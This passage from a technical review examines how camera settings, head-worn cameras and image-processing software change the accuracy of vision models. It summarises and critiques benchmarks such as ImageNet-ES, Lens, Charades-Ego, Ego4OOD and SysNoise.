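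| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h (image-text) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g (self-supervised) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the best setting, these models lost at most about 6 points from photographing the screen, so the settings caused most of the loss. The larger models lost less, but even DINOv2-g, with 1.1 billion parameters, lost 10 points under auto exposure.

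For three of these five models, auto exposure surprisingly did worse than the average of 27 settings, many of them deliberately bad. Baek and colleagues explain that auto exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, which may not suit a model. The testbed may also have contributed, because light meters have trouble with a bright screen in a dark room.

The camera's settings mattered much more than the lamps. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with the best settings and 4.5% with the worst. Switching the lamps off changed accuracy under auto exposure by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model, and by at most 18.2 points under any manual setting. The lamps mattered so little partly because the screen produced its own light. The screen was also flat and its picture still, so a long exposure caused no motion blur and a wide aperture left no part of the picture out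 of focus. Exposure time and aperture therefore affected accuracy mainly through brightness and noise, and the experiment was a poor test of their other effects.

Standard augmentation, which alters training pictures by software, hardly improved accuracy on ImageNet-ES. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with only cropping, resizing and flipping, it scored 49.6%, and simple colour changes raised this to 50.4%. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort pictures more heavily, raised accuracy on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES to 49.1%.

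Real captures worked better. Replacing half of the training pictures with them brought accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8%, without DeepAugment or AugMix. However, those captures came from the same camera and screen as the test, so the result doesn't show that a network would be more accurate on images from another camera. The ready-made ResNet-50 with strong augmentation in the table did gain a lot, but Baek and colleagues also list a larger pretraining set for it, so augmentation may not explain the whole gain.

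### Letting the model choose

If the right setting recovers so much accuracy, a camera could search for it. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called Lens.

1. The camera photographs the scene with several candidate settings.
2. The recogniser, with its weights unchanged, labels every picture.
3. The software records the model's confidence in each picture, meaning the highest probability that it gives to any class.
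4. The system keeps the picture with the highest confidence, along with its label.

With x_p for the picture taken at setting p, the choice is

p̂ = argmax_p max_c P(c | x_p).

Lens requires no labels and no training. Its main weakness, which Baek and colleagues acknowledge, is that a network can be very confident and still be wrong.

To test it, they added a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 printed pictures, taken under six lighting arrangements. The table gives the average accuracy of twelve models.

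| Choice of settings | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting for both collections | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best of 27 for each picture and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both collections. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, since it counts a picture as correct if the model was right on any of 27 attempts. Some of those successes must be lucky guesses, which helps explain why 95.4% exceeds the 90.7% the models scored on the original pictures.

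On the prints, Lens was only 1.5 points better than a fixed setting that Baek and colleagues could find only by looking at the results. On the screen, the advantage was 12 points, but the fixed setting was a compromise between two collections. The best setting for the screen alone, from the 2024 study, averages 88.0% over the eleven models that appear in both papers, while Lens averages 85.7%. Finding such a setting requires labelled test pictures, which Lens doesn't need. Even so, much of Lens's gain seems to come from avoiding auto exposure rather than from adapting to each scene.

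Capturing all 27 pictures of a scene took 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds. With this change, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose slightly on the screen, from 77.8% to 78.6%, but fell on the prints from 39.6% to 31.4%, presumably because dim prints need the longer exposures.

Adjusting the network instead of the camera was less successful. Recalculating the normalisation statistics, as Schneider and colleagues had done for ImageNet-C, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on automatic exposures of the screen from 39.2% to 34.2%. It raised accuracy on the prints from 13.1% to 20.0%, but Lens reached 34.6%.

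### A repeat with other prints

*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the print experiment with 20 of the same source pictures, a different camera and five levels of light. It also varied the size of the prints and the camera's zoom, and included photographs of four scale models: a dog, a frog and two cars. The table gives averages over the same twelve model configurations.

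| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| The original ImageNet-ES Diverse photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small prints | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large prints | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Scale models | 62.5% | 51.4% |

The advantage of Lens disappeared in every new set-up. With the small prints, which were meant to reproduce the original procedure, Lens scored about the same as before (52.3% against 49.0%), while the score for auto exposure nearly doubled. Lens had therefore probably looked so good because auto exposure was poor in the original testbed. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the original camera metered the whole white page and left the small picture on it too dark. They could not check this without the uncropped photographs, and differences in printing, lighting or cameras might also explain the poor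 auto exposure.

There are too few pictures for the small differences in favour of auto exposure on the prints to mean anything. The scale models gave only twelve cases per network, so a single case changes the score by 8.3 points. The repeat removes most of the reason to expect Lens to do better with a new camera, but it doesn't show that auto exposure is better than Lens.

The difficulty of the printed benchmark is somewhat in doubt, because some of the loss on small prints comes from the printing, which no camera setting can repair. Small prints used one printer dot per pixel at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide came out about 2 centimetres across. Large prints were 13 centimetres across, and the larger size alone raised accuracy under auto exposure by 32 points.

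### Real objects and vision-language models

A larger test avoids the printing problem by using real objects. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged 100 scenes of everyday things such as cups, ties and keyboards on a grey cloth and photographed them with one DSLR at two light levels. Exposure times ranged from 1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds. After they discarded pictures that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 remained.

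All 23 classifiers did best within about two stops of the ideal exposure, where one stop doubles or halves the light. They did worse on dark pictures than on overexposed ones. The 16 object detectors, which also have to locate each object, did worse on overexposed pictures. Networks probably do worse on badly exposed pictures because their training sets contain few of them. Where the camera settings of pictures in common training sets are known, they cluster around a few values, and photographers used automatic modes for 50 to 80% of the pictures.

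Camera settings affected the models' results even when brightness was held constant. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped pictures of the same scene taken at the same exposure but with different combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They called a group unstable if the standard deviation of a model's scores exceeded their mean. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a group is unstable only if the model was right on some of the pictures but fewer than half. Even the five best classifiers were unstable on nearly 10% of the groups. The true share of inconsistent groups must be higher, since a model that was right on two thirds of a group counts as stable.

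They also asked 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, to name and count the objects. For comparison, 43 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On well-exposed pictures, the people scored 89% and the best model 80%. Over all exposures, the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, beat the people by 77% to 66%, because the people could only guess when a picture looked black. A network receives the pixel values, so it can use differences in brightness too small for a person to see. The best of these models date from 2024, well before today's leading systems.

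*Measurement Plasticity* tested the image-text model CLIP on both ImageNet-ES collections. CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original pictures to 49.0% on automatic-exposure photos of the screen and 37.7% on those of the prints. Existing methods that adapt the model or its predictions to each picture raised these accuracies to at most 58.2% and 41.7%. Some of these methods were also given artificially brightened and recoloured copies of each picture, which usually made them worse.

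Lens raised CLIP to 82.5% on the screen and 61.1% on the prints, and another method, MVP, reached 87.9% and 67.3%. MVP also takes many pictures of each scene. It keeps those whose internal features are statistically closest to ImageNet's, makes altered copies of them, and takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions on those copies. One researcher worked on the MVP study as well as on ImageNet-ES and Lens. All the tests use the same two collections, so the doubts about auto exposure on the prints apply here too. Nobody has yet shown that MVP would keep its advantage with a camera that exposes the prints properly.

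CLIP's features also reflect which type of camera took a picture. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with camera data from Flickr. For a typical photograph, 70% of its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. For DINOv2 the share was 54%. Differences in subject may explain some of this clustering, since people photograph different things with a phone. But when Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each picture, a simple classifier using features from image-text models still identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, and over 30% with some models, compared with 11% for guessing.

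### Retinal cameras

In eye clinics, a change of camera can affect a diagnosis. Recognisers can grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) sorted EyePACS, a large public collection, by camera brand. They trained a ResNet-50 on images from one brand and tested it on images from all five.

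Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the model's five severity grades with the correct ones:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)².

O_ij is the number of eyes with correct grade i and predicted grade j, and E_ij is the number expected if the two grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Confusing grade 0 with grade 4 counts 16 times as much as being off by one grade.

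| Camera brand | Without adaptation | After adjusting the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A (training brand) | 0.877 | – |
| B | 0.743 | 0.740 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.852 |
| D | 0.737 | 0.781 |
| E | 0.796 | 0.804 |

Yang and colleagues blame differences in sharpness and colour. Crisp edges help to distinguish hard exudates (deposits left by leaking blood vessels) from drusen (another kind of deposit), and a shift in colour balance can make a speck of dust look like a small haemorrhage. Sharpness and colour both depend on the camera's software as well as its optics, so this is partly a processing shift.

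The patients may differ too, since nobody photographed the same eyes with every brand. In a second collection, from more than 20 Chinese hospitals, 32% of the training brand's pictures showed disease that needed referral, compared with 38% to 65% for each of the other four brands. If EyePACS has a similar imbalance, some of the loss in the table comes from a different mix of patients.

The last column of the table helps separate the two causes. For each of the other brands, Yang and colleagues trained a network to add a small correction to every picture, so that a second network could no longer tell its features from those of brand A. The correction recovered about 60% of the loss for brand C and 30% for brand D. Since the patients and the grading model stayed the same, at least that much of the loss probably came from the look of the pictures. The correction recovered nothing for brand B,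 although an existing method, CycleGAN, raised that score to 0.782. CycleGAN made the results worse for brands C and E. Yang and colleagues warn that such methods can add false lesions to the pictures, so they limited theirs to small corrections.

Yang and colleagues describe two earlier screening systems that also avoid the problem. The developers of one collected training pictures from most of the main camera brands, which was very expensive. The other system's developers restricted it to a single camera model, which only some clinics can afford.

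## Head-worn cameras, where the device also changes the content

Someone photographing a kettle with a DSLR walks up to it, centres it, focuses, and deletes the bad shots. A camera on the forehead of someone making tea records whatever is in front of the face. Hands hide half the kettle, the wall blurs as the head turns, and the kettle appears from above or at the edge of the picture. Researchers call this footage egocentric or first-person, and they use exocentric or third-person for footage from a camera that films the activity from outside.

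A pure sensor shift changes the measurement m but not the scenes. A worn camera also changes the distribution of scenes and labels, P(S,Y), because nobody chooses the pictures. The total loss of accuracy can therefore come from at least four differences.

- Image quality: the lens, the sensor and the movement of the head affect sharpness, noise and colour.
- Viewpoint: the camera looks down at the wearer's own hands and almost never sees the wearer's face.
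- Framing: objects are off-centre, cut off by the edge of the picture or hidden behind a hand.
- Label frequency: a day of worn footage has a great many cups and door handles and very few giraffes.

An experimenter can equalise these factors one at a time by blurring the sharper pictures, matching the angles, cropping objects to the same relative size, or drawing equal numbers of pictures from each class. If the loss shrinks after one of these changes, the factor that was equalised probably contributed to it.

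### A model experiment with photographs and video

Kalogeiton, Ferrari and Schmid (2015), in *Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection*, worked through a list of this kind. They compared ordinary photographs with frames from YouTube videos, not head-worn cameras, but the procedure would carry over. They used ten classes of moving things, such as dogs and trains, and first gave both training sets the same number of examples of each class, 3,907 in all, so that label frequency in training couldn't explain any difference.

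They then trained one detector on photographs and another on video frames, and tested both on the same pictures. For each remaining factor, they measured both training sets, altered them until they matched on that factor, and trained again. The table gives the results for R-CNN, a leading detector at the time, in points of mean average precision. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above.

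| Training sets | Advantage of photograph training, tested on photographs | Advantage of video training, tested on video frames |
|---|---|---|
| Software draws the boxes around objects in the video | 27.3 | – |
| People draw the boxes | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| No near-identical examples | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Photographs blurred to match the video | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Same range of views and poses | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The first step deals with annotation, because the weaker of two automatic methods drew an acceptable box only 24% of the time. The second deals with repetition, because about half of the video examples were near-copies of others, compared with 3% of the photographs. In the third, Kalogeiton and colleagues blurred the photographs sideways, by about eight pixels on average, until their edges were as weak as those in the video. In the last, they kept only examples with a close counterpart in the other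 set, which left 551 in each set.

Blurring the training photographs narrowed the 27.3-point gap by 8.7 points because it made the photograph-trained detector worse on the sharp test photographs, not because the other detector improved. This doesn't show that blur caused that part of the gap. If a mismatch in sharpness had been hurting the photograph-trained detector on video, blurring its training photographs should have raised its score there, but the score fell by another 2.7 points (right-hand column). Either sharpness wasn't the problem, or a sideways smear is a poor imitation of real video blur.

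Matching the views and poses is the only step in the table that narrowed both gaps, by 4.3 and 6.9 points, so it is the best evidence that the content of the pictures mattered. For example, horses jumping over hurdles appeared in the photographs but not in the videos. This factor combines viewpoint with pose, occlusion and subtypes of each class, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the narrowing was due to viewpoint alone.

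Objects filled an average of 26% of the frame in the photographs and 25% in the video, and about a third of them were cut off by the frame's edge in both, so framing needed no correction. Video from a worn camera would be unlikely to match the framing of photographs so closely.

Kalogeiton and colleagues repeated the experiment with two larger collections, and both final gaps were below 1.5 points. This time, removing near-copies did not change the gap on photographs, while blurring closed more of it because the videos were less sharp. The contribution of each factor therefore depends on the collections, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a head-worn camera.

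### The same activities from outside and from the head

In *Actor and Observer*, Sigurdsson, Gupta and colleagues (2018) compared the two views directly by asking people to act out a short script at home twice, once in front of a camera and once with a camera on their forehead. The resulting dataset, Charades-Ego, has 112 people and 157 activities. Each pair of videos has the same person, home and script, which removes most of the differences in label frequency.

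The camera still changed what people did. Some held it against their forehead and did the activity with one hand, and only 59.4% of the submitted videos showed people using both hands. Many first-person frames showed only a wall, a door or a blur.

*Charades-Ego* (Sigurdsson, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) then tested a network trained on third-person video from an earlier collection, and versions of it trained further on the Charades-Ego data. The scores are mean average precision.

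| Training | Third-person test | First-person test |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person only | 23.3 | 19.5 |
| Further training on first-person video | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Further training on both | 23.2 | 28.2 |
| Random guessing | 7.2 | 7.1 |

The original network scored only 3.8 points lower on first-person video than on third-person video. A fair measure of the loss compares it with a network trained for the first-person test, which scored 7.6 points higher on that test. First-person video was apparently no harder once a network had been trained on it. The retrained network had also seen more video, so 7.6 may be a little too high. More video can't be the whole explanation, because further training on both kinds did not improve the third-person score.

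The labels are also a weak point, because annotators saw the two videos of a pair side by side and used the third-person one to help label the first-person one. A label may therefore describe something the head-worn camera never recorded. Agreement between annotators was 77.0% for third-person video and 72.8% for first-person video.

Later collections recorded both views at the same time. In *Synchronization is All You Need*, Quattrocchi, Furnari and colleagues (2023) trained networks to divide a video into its successive steps, using Assembly101, in which people put together and take apart toys, and cooking videos from EgoExo4D. Their edit score compares the predicted order of steps with the correct one, and 100 is perfect. The loss from the shift is the table's third column minus its fourth.

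| Collection | Fixed camera to fixed camera | Worn to worn | Fixed to worn | Loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-Ego (average precision) | 23.3 | 27.1 | 19.5 | 7.6 |
| Assembly101 (edit score) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| EgoExo4D (edit score) | 21.6 | 28.7 | 20.6 | 8.2 |

Quattrocchi and colleagues call the gap on EgoExo4D limited because they compare scores of 20.6 and 21.6. This comparison hides most of the loss, because the worn camera gave a much better view of the cooking than the fixed cameras, whose positions varied from video to video. A network trained on worn footage scored 28.7. The test had only 44 videos, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

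The large loss on Assembly101 combines the effects of the device and how it is used. The head-worn cameras were monochrome and recorded 640 by 480 pixels, while the fixed ones recorded colour at 1920 by 1080. Training on fixed-camera video reduced to the same size and converted to greyscale would have been a simple way to remove part of the device's effect.

Much of the lost accuracy can be recovered if synchronised video from both cameras is available. A network trained on fixed-camera video with DINOv2 features scored 12.6 on worn-camera video. Quattrocchi and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first, using about ten hours of synchronised but unlabelled video pairs, much as Gupta, Hoffman and Malik had done with colour and depth. The second network scored 28.6, slightly above the 26.4 of a network trained on labelled worn-camera video with the same features. The best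 method without synchronised pairs scored 17.8. The worn-camera video evidently contained the necessary information, but the original network couldn't use it.

### Newer video-language models

Average scores suggest that large models handle first-person video almost as well as third-person video. *EgoExo-Con* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a described event happens in a given part of a video, using synchronised pairs of videos from the two views. Four people checked that each event was visible in both views, so missing evidence should not explain the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 70.4% of the time on third-person videos and 70.1% on first-person videos.

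But the model was right in both views for only 52.3% of the questions. It was therefore right only in the outside view for about 18% of them, and only in the head-worn view for about another 18%. If its results in the two views had been unrelated, it would have been right in both about 49% of the time. People were right in both 89.4% of the time. GPT-5 was right in both 52.5% of the time, and a program that always says yes would be right in both 50% of the time.

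Whether models do better with a head-worn camera or a third-person view depends on the activity. Most models did better with the third-person view on Charades-Ego, where people move around and the head-worn camera swings with them. On LEMMA, another collection of household activities, most did better with the head-worn camera. Jung and colleagues suggest that a person who stays in one place gives the camera a clear view of hands and objects.

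Training on first-person video isn't always the best remedy either. One model, TimeSuite, correctly located events in the first-person Charades-Ego videos 68.7% of the time after training on third-person clips, 61.5% after training on first-person clips, and 61.1% after training on both. Another model, TimeChat, did slightly better with first-person training than with third-person training.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VUDG*, found that egocentric video is not always harder for models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79.8% of multiple-choice questions about egocentric clips correctly, its best result among 11 kinds of video. Its average across all 11 was 72.1%, and its score on shaky video was 68.1%. However, the questions differed between kinds of video, and the same Qwen model had helped to choose the videos, which may have favoured clips it could interpret.

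These models date from 2025 or earlier. *EgoExo-Next* (2026) introduces a harder test, in which a model sees events from one view and must pick the image that shows what happens next, sometimes from the other view. Current models performed well below people, and the gap was largest when they had to both switch from the head-worn view to the outside view and predict the next step. The test measures reasoning across views, not how much accuracy a recogniser loses when its camera changes.

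### Other kitchens, other wearers

A worn camera also records the particular rooms its wearer uses. In *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) introduced EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset in which 32 people filmed themselves in their own kitchens. They tested models separately on kitchens that were in the training set and kitchens that were not. In the smaller experiment with sound described earlier, the video network did clearly worse in a new kitchen.

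Such a loss can't be attributed to the kitchen alone, because the cook changes too. *Egocentric zone-aware action recognition across environments* (2024) points out that the adaptation test in the extended version of EPIC-Kitchens combines a change of kitchen with a gap in time, since some kitchens appear in both halves. According to *SADA* (2023), the later videos also came from a newer camera and were steadier.

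*What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?* (2023) directly tests whether a model can learn what "cut" looks like from cooks in one country and recognise it when a mechanic does it in another. Its dataset, ARGO1M, has about a million clips from Ego4D, a very large collection of head-worn video from around the world. Each test combines a kind of activity and a place that are both absent from training.

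### Ego4OOD and its score for covariate shift

Vaseqi and Clark (2026), in *Ego4OOD*, object to the labels in ARGO1M, whose 60 classes are verbs with overlapping meanings, such as "take", "lift", "carry" and "bring". A clip of someone bringing down a metal iron is labelled "bring", although "lower" is also a class and fits just as well. Tearing a sachet is labelled "tear" in one clip and "open" in another. A clip labelled "pat" shows no patting during the marked interval.

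If annotators in different places choose differently between such words, P(Y|X) changes along with P(X), and a low score is no longer evidence that the new place looks different. To keep this concept shift small, Vaseqi and Clark merged 203 kinds of short, precisely timed events from Ego4D into nine broad categories, such as food preparation and gardening. Ego4OOD has 20,096 clips from eight places, and in each test a model trains on seven places and is tested on the eighth.

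They score how far each place's clips differ from the rest as follows.

1. A pretrained video network turns every clip into a list of features.
2. A clustering program groups the clips, and the centre of the nearest group replaces each clip's own features.
3. The average of these centres over all clips from one place becomes that place's prototype.
4. The score is μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean distance from this prototype to the other seven and σ is the standard deviation of those distances.

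The table compares the scores with the accuracy of a simple two-layer network and of CIR, a method from the ARGO1M study that also uses written descriptions in training.

| Place held out | Shift score | CIR | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6.78 | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| Facebook Reality Labs office | 5.90 | 25.7% | 36.2% |
| Minnesota | 5.55 | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| United Kingdom | 5.33 | 63.3% | 65.4% |
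| Saudi Arabia | 5.32 | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Carnegie Mellon, US | 5.31 | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| Italy | 5.30 | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| Japan | 5.25 | 77.3% | 77.7% |

Vaseqi and Clark conclude that the score is an effective predictor of difficulty. The results partly support this. The three places with the highest scores have the three lowest accuracies for both methods, although the office is harder than India, which has the highest score. The rank correlation between score and accuracy is about −0.7. But the other five places have scores within 0.08 of each other and accuracies ranging from 52% to 78%, so the score is of little use for telling them apart.

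The score also depends heavily on India. India's prototype is about 6.3 from the others on average, with little variation. Italy's mean distance to the other seven places is 1.34, so its distances total about 9.4. Subtracting roughly 6.3 for India leaves an average of about 0.5 for the remaining six. Most of Italy's score of 5.30 therefore reflects its distance from India, and the same is true of the other places. Leaving India out could change their order considerably.

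Ego4OOD gives no accuracy for a model trained and tested in the same place, so the differences between rows do not measure the accuracy lost to the shift. Some places may have harder clips, and class frequencies differ too, with a lot of food preparation in India.

CIR averages 55.7% on Ego4OOD and 24.9% on ARGO1M, a difference Vaseqi and Clark attribute largely to Ego4OOD's clearer labels. But its broader categories are also easier to recognise, and a model can often identify gardening from the garden. Their criticism of ARGO1M is based on a handful of clips, and they acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of concept shift. Ego4OOD's nine categories also no longer test whether a model can recognise the same action in different settings, because a cook's cutting now counts as food preparation and a builder's as construction.

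### A DSLR strapped to a head

Suppose somebody straps a DSLR to their forehead and makes tea. If the device causes the loss of accuracy, this footage should be about as easy to recognise as a photographer's DSLR pictures. If the way people use a worn camera causes it, the footage should be about as hard as that from an ordinary head-worn camera. Let A(device, use) be the accuracy of one fixed model. Then

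A(DSLR, held) − A(small, worn) = [A(DSLR, held) − A(DSLR, worn)] + [A(DSLR, worn) − A(small, worn)].

The first bracket is the loss due to the use, and the second is the loss due to the device. The two interact, most obviously through motion blur. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second and the small camera exposes each frame for 1/50 of a second, the picture moves by 2 degrees during the exposure, which is a smear of 20 pixels at 10 pixels per degree. A DSLR with a wider lens opening might expose each frame for only 1/500 of a second, which cuts the smear to 2 pixels. On a tripod in front of a still kettle, neither camera would show motion blur, so the DSLR would lose this advantage.

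A complete experiment therefore needs a fourth set of pictures, taken by a photographer with the small camera. Nobody seems to have tested all four. Charades-Ego comes closest to changing only how the camera is used, since each person filmed both versions, in many cases probably with the same camera, and it still shows a loss of up to 7.6 points. The strapped DSLR would probably lose a good deal of accuracy too, because a better lens doesn't stop hands from blocking the view or keep the kettle in the frame.

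## Camera software, decoding and resizing

Different software can turn the same raw file into different pictures. In the earlier notation, a processing shift changes the model's input from p(r) to p′(r), while the raw recording r stays the same. A new camera usually changes r too, so an engineer needs the raw-file test to tell whether software alone could cause the difference.

### The steps inside a camera

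The image signal processor (ISP) does most of this processing. Oala and colleagues describe a typical order of steps, though manufacturers can rearrange them or add others.

1. Black level: a sensor gives a small reading even in darkness, and this step subtracts it. That lowers the average brightness and restores the contrast between dark areas. If the offset is 64 and two dark surfaces add 10 and 20, the readings are 74 and 84. After the subtraction, one surface is twice as bright as the other instead of 14% brighter.
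2. Demosaicing: the software estimates the two colours missing at each grid point from the neighbours. Neighbouring pixels become more alike, and fine patterns can pick up false colours.
3. White balance: the software multiplies each colour channel by a factor to cancel the colour of the light. Under a warm lamp, a grey card might read 200 in red, 160 in green and 80 in blue, and factors of 0.8, 1 and 2 make it grey again. This changes the average of each channel and doubles the noise in blue.
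4. Colour correction: each output channel becomes a mixture of all three, which changes the saturation and how strongly the channels correlate.
5. Sharpening: this exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, so it strengthens high spatial frequencies. An edge between values of 100 and 200 might become one between 83 and 217.
6. Denoising: the software replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbourhood. Averaging nine pixels with independent noise cuts the noise to a third, but it also flattens fur and fabric.
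7. Tone curve: this usually brightens the dark areas, which changes the distribution of brightness. A common curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2. It turns 0.01 and 0.02 into 0.12 and 0.17, but 0.50 and 0.51 both become about 0.73. The same difference in the raw data ends up about seven times larger in the shadows.

Manufacturers traditionally tune these steps for human viewers. Errors and lost information can build up from one step to the next, according to *FreqAdapt* (2026), a study of object detection from raw data.

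### New software on old raw files

Many robustness tests add noise or blur to images that camera software has already processed. Oala and colleagues object that the result, p(r) + ξ, where p is the processing, r is the raw file and ξ is the added corruption, may be an image that no camera software would produce from any raw file. They instead change p and keep the raw files and labels fixed.

They collected two sets of raw images, one of white blood cells under a microscope and one of cars seen from a drone. They combined three demosaicing, two sharpening and two denoising methods to make twelve versions of the processing pipeline p. They trained a network on images from each version and tested each network on all twelve, then repeated the tests with artificial corruptions at medium strength. Scores are accuracy for the cells and intersection over union for the cars.

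| Task | Same software as in training | Changed software | Artificial corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars from a drone | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Changing the software lowers accuracy slightly on average, although one of the twelve versions lowered accuracy on blood cells much more than the others. The gap between the last two columns depends on how strong the corruptions are, and no strength of blur obviously corresponds to a new demosaicing method. Oala and colleagues accept that the two tests aren't directly comparable.

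Their better argument is that testing under changed software and testing under corruptions can favor different models. On the blood cells, none of the three training versions that did best under changed software were among the three that did best under corruptions. Chance may explain some of this, because most of the differences between versions were small.

To find out which steps a model is sensitive to, they wrote the processing so that every step is differentiable. A program can then calculate how a slight change in each setting θ would affect the recogniser's loss. It searches for new settings θ′ that minimise

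λ‖p_θ(r) − p_θ′(r)‖² − loss(f(p_θ′(r)), y).

The first term keeps the new picture close to the old one, and the second rewards mistakes by the recogniser f. For the blood cells, changing the black level and the denoising settings harmed accuracy most. Changing the blur setting altered the pictures almost twice as much as changing the black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. The size of a change in pixels is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall. Since the search chooses settings that make a particular model fail, it counts as an attack under the earlier definition. It finds weaknesses but doesn't show how often real cameras would expose them.

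The same gradients can be used to improve the processing. When the program adjusted the processing settings while training the blood-cell network, accuracy during the first half of training was up to 25 points higher than with fixed settings, but there was no such benefit on the drone task.

Software tuned to a recogniser may work badly with another sensor, though. *UniISP* (2026) reports object detection on low-light raw photographs from a Nikon camera. The detector's mean average precision was 34.5 with ordinary colour pictures. It rose to 38.4 with learned processing trained on Nikon files, but fell to 32.1 with processing trained on Sony files.

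### Five phones in front of one screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how often an image classifier's label changes with the phone that took the photograph. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and photographed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 network labelled every photograph.

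The model's accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this rate "instability". They then varied parts of the process in separate experiments.

| What varied | Instability |
|---|---|
| The whole phone (five models) | 14–17% |
| Raw conversion (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 14.11% |
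| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.66% |
| Processor and operating system (five other phones) | 0.64% |

Comparing accuracies hides most of the instability in the conversion experiment. The network scored 54.75% with ImageMagick and 49.96% with Photoshop, a difference of less than 5 points, but the instability was 14.11%. The network must therefore have been right only with ImageMagick on about 9.5% of the pictures and right only with Photoshop on about 4.7%, and these changes partly cancel out in the overall accuracy.

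In the last experiment, the phones labelled stored pictures instead of taking new ones. Their labels disagreed slightly because two of the phones decoded the same JPEG files into different pixel values. All five phones agreed when the pictures were PNG files.

The rates in the table are not shares of the 14 to 17%, since the three lower rows add up to more than 24% and each experiment compared a different number of versions. Cidon and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from how phones process images, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. They converted raw files from the iPhone and the Samsung phone with the same software, which should have removed most of the disagreement, but it fell by only 11.5% of its previous value.

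One explanation is that the phones had already processed their "raw" files before saving them. Another is that ImageMagick and Photoshop differ more than the two phones' ISPs do, in which case the 14.11% overstates the effect of the ISP. The lenses, sensors and random noise must also contribute. Even two shots taken about a second apart by the same untouched phone could produce the labels "water bottle" and then "bubble".

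Training the network to give similar outputs for two versions of a picture reduced the disagreement between its predictions on iPhone and Samsung photographs. The disagreement was 7.22% after ordinary further training on Samsung photographs, 3.91% with the matching iPhone photographs added, and 4.22% with only ten iPhone photographs per class.

### Different software in training and use

A recogniser can also receive different pixels from the same JPEG file. Developers often train with one set of software libraries and deploy on a chip that uses another. *SysNoise* (2023) is a benchmark that covers several causes of such mismatches.

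- Decoders use different approximations to turn JPEG data into pixels, often to save time.
- Many video chips store brightness and colour separately, with less detail for colour, and the conversion back to red, green and blue is inexact.
- Resizing routines use different formulas to combine neighbouring pixels.
- Some chips calculate with 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. This changes the recogniser and not its input, so it isn't strictly a domain shift.

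The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the points lost to each mismatch. The decoder and resizing columns are averages over several alternatives.

| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizing | Colour conversion | 8-bit numbers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet (very small) | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
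| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

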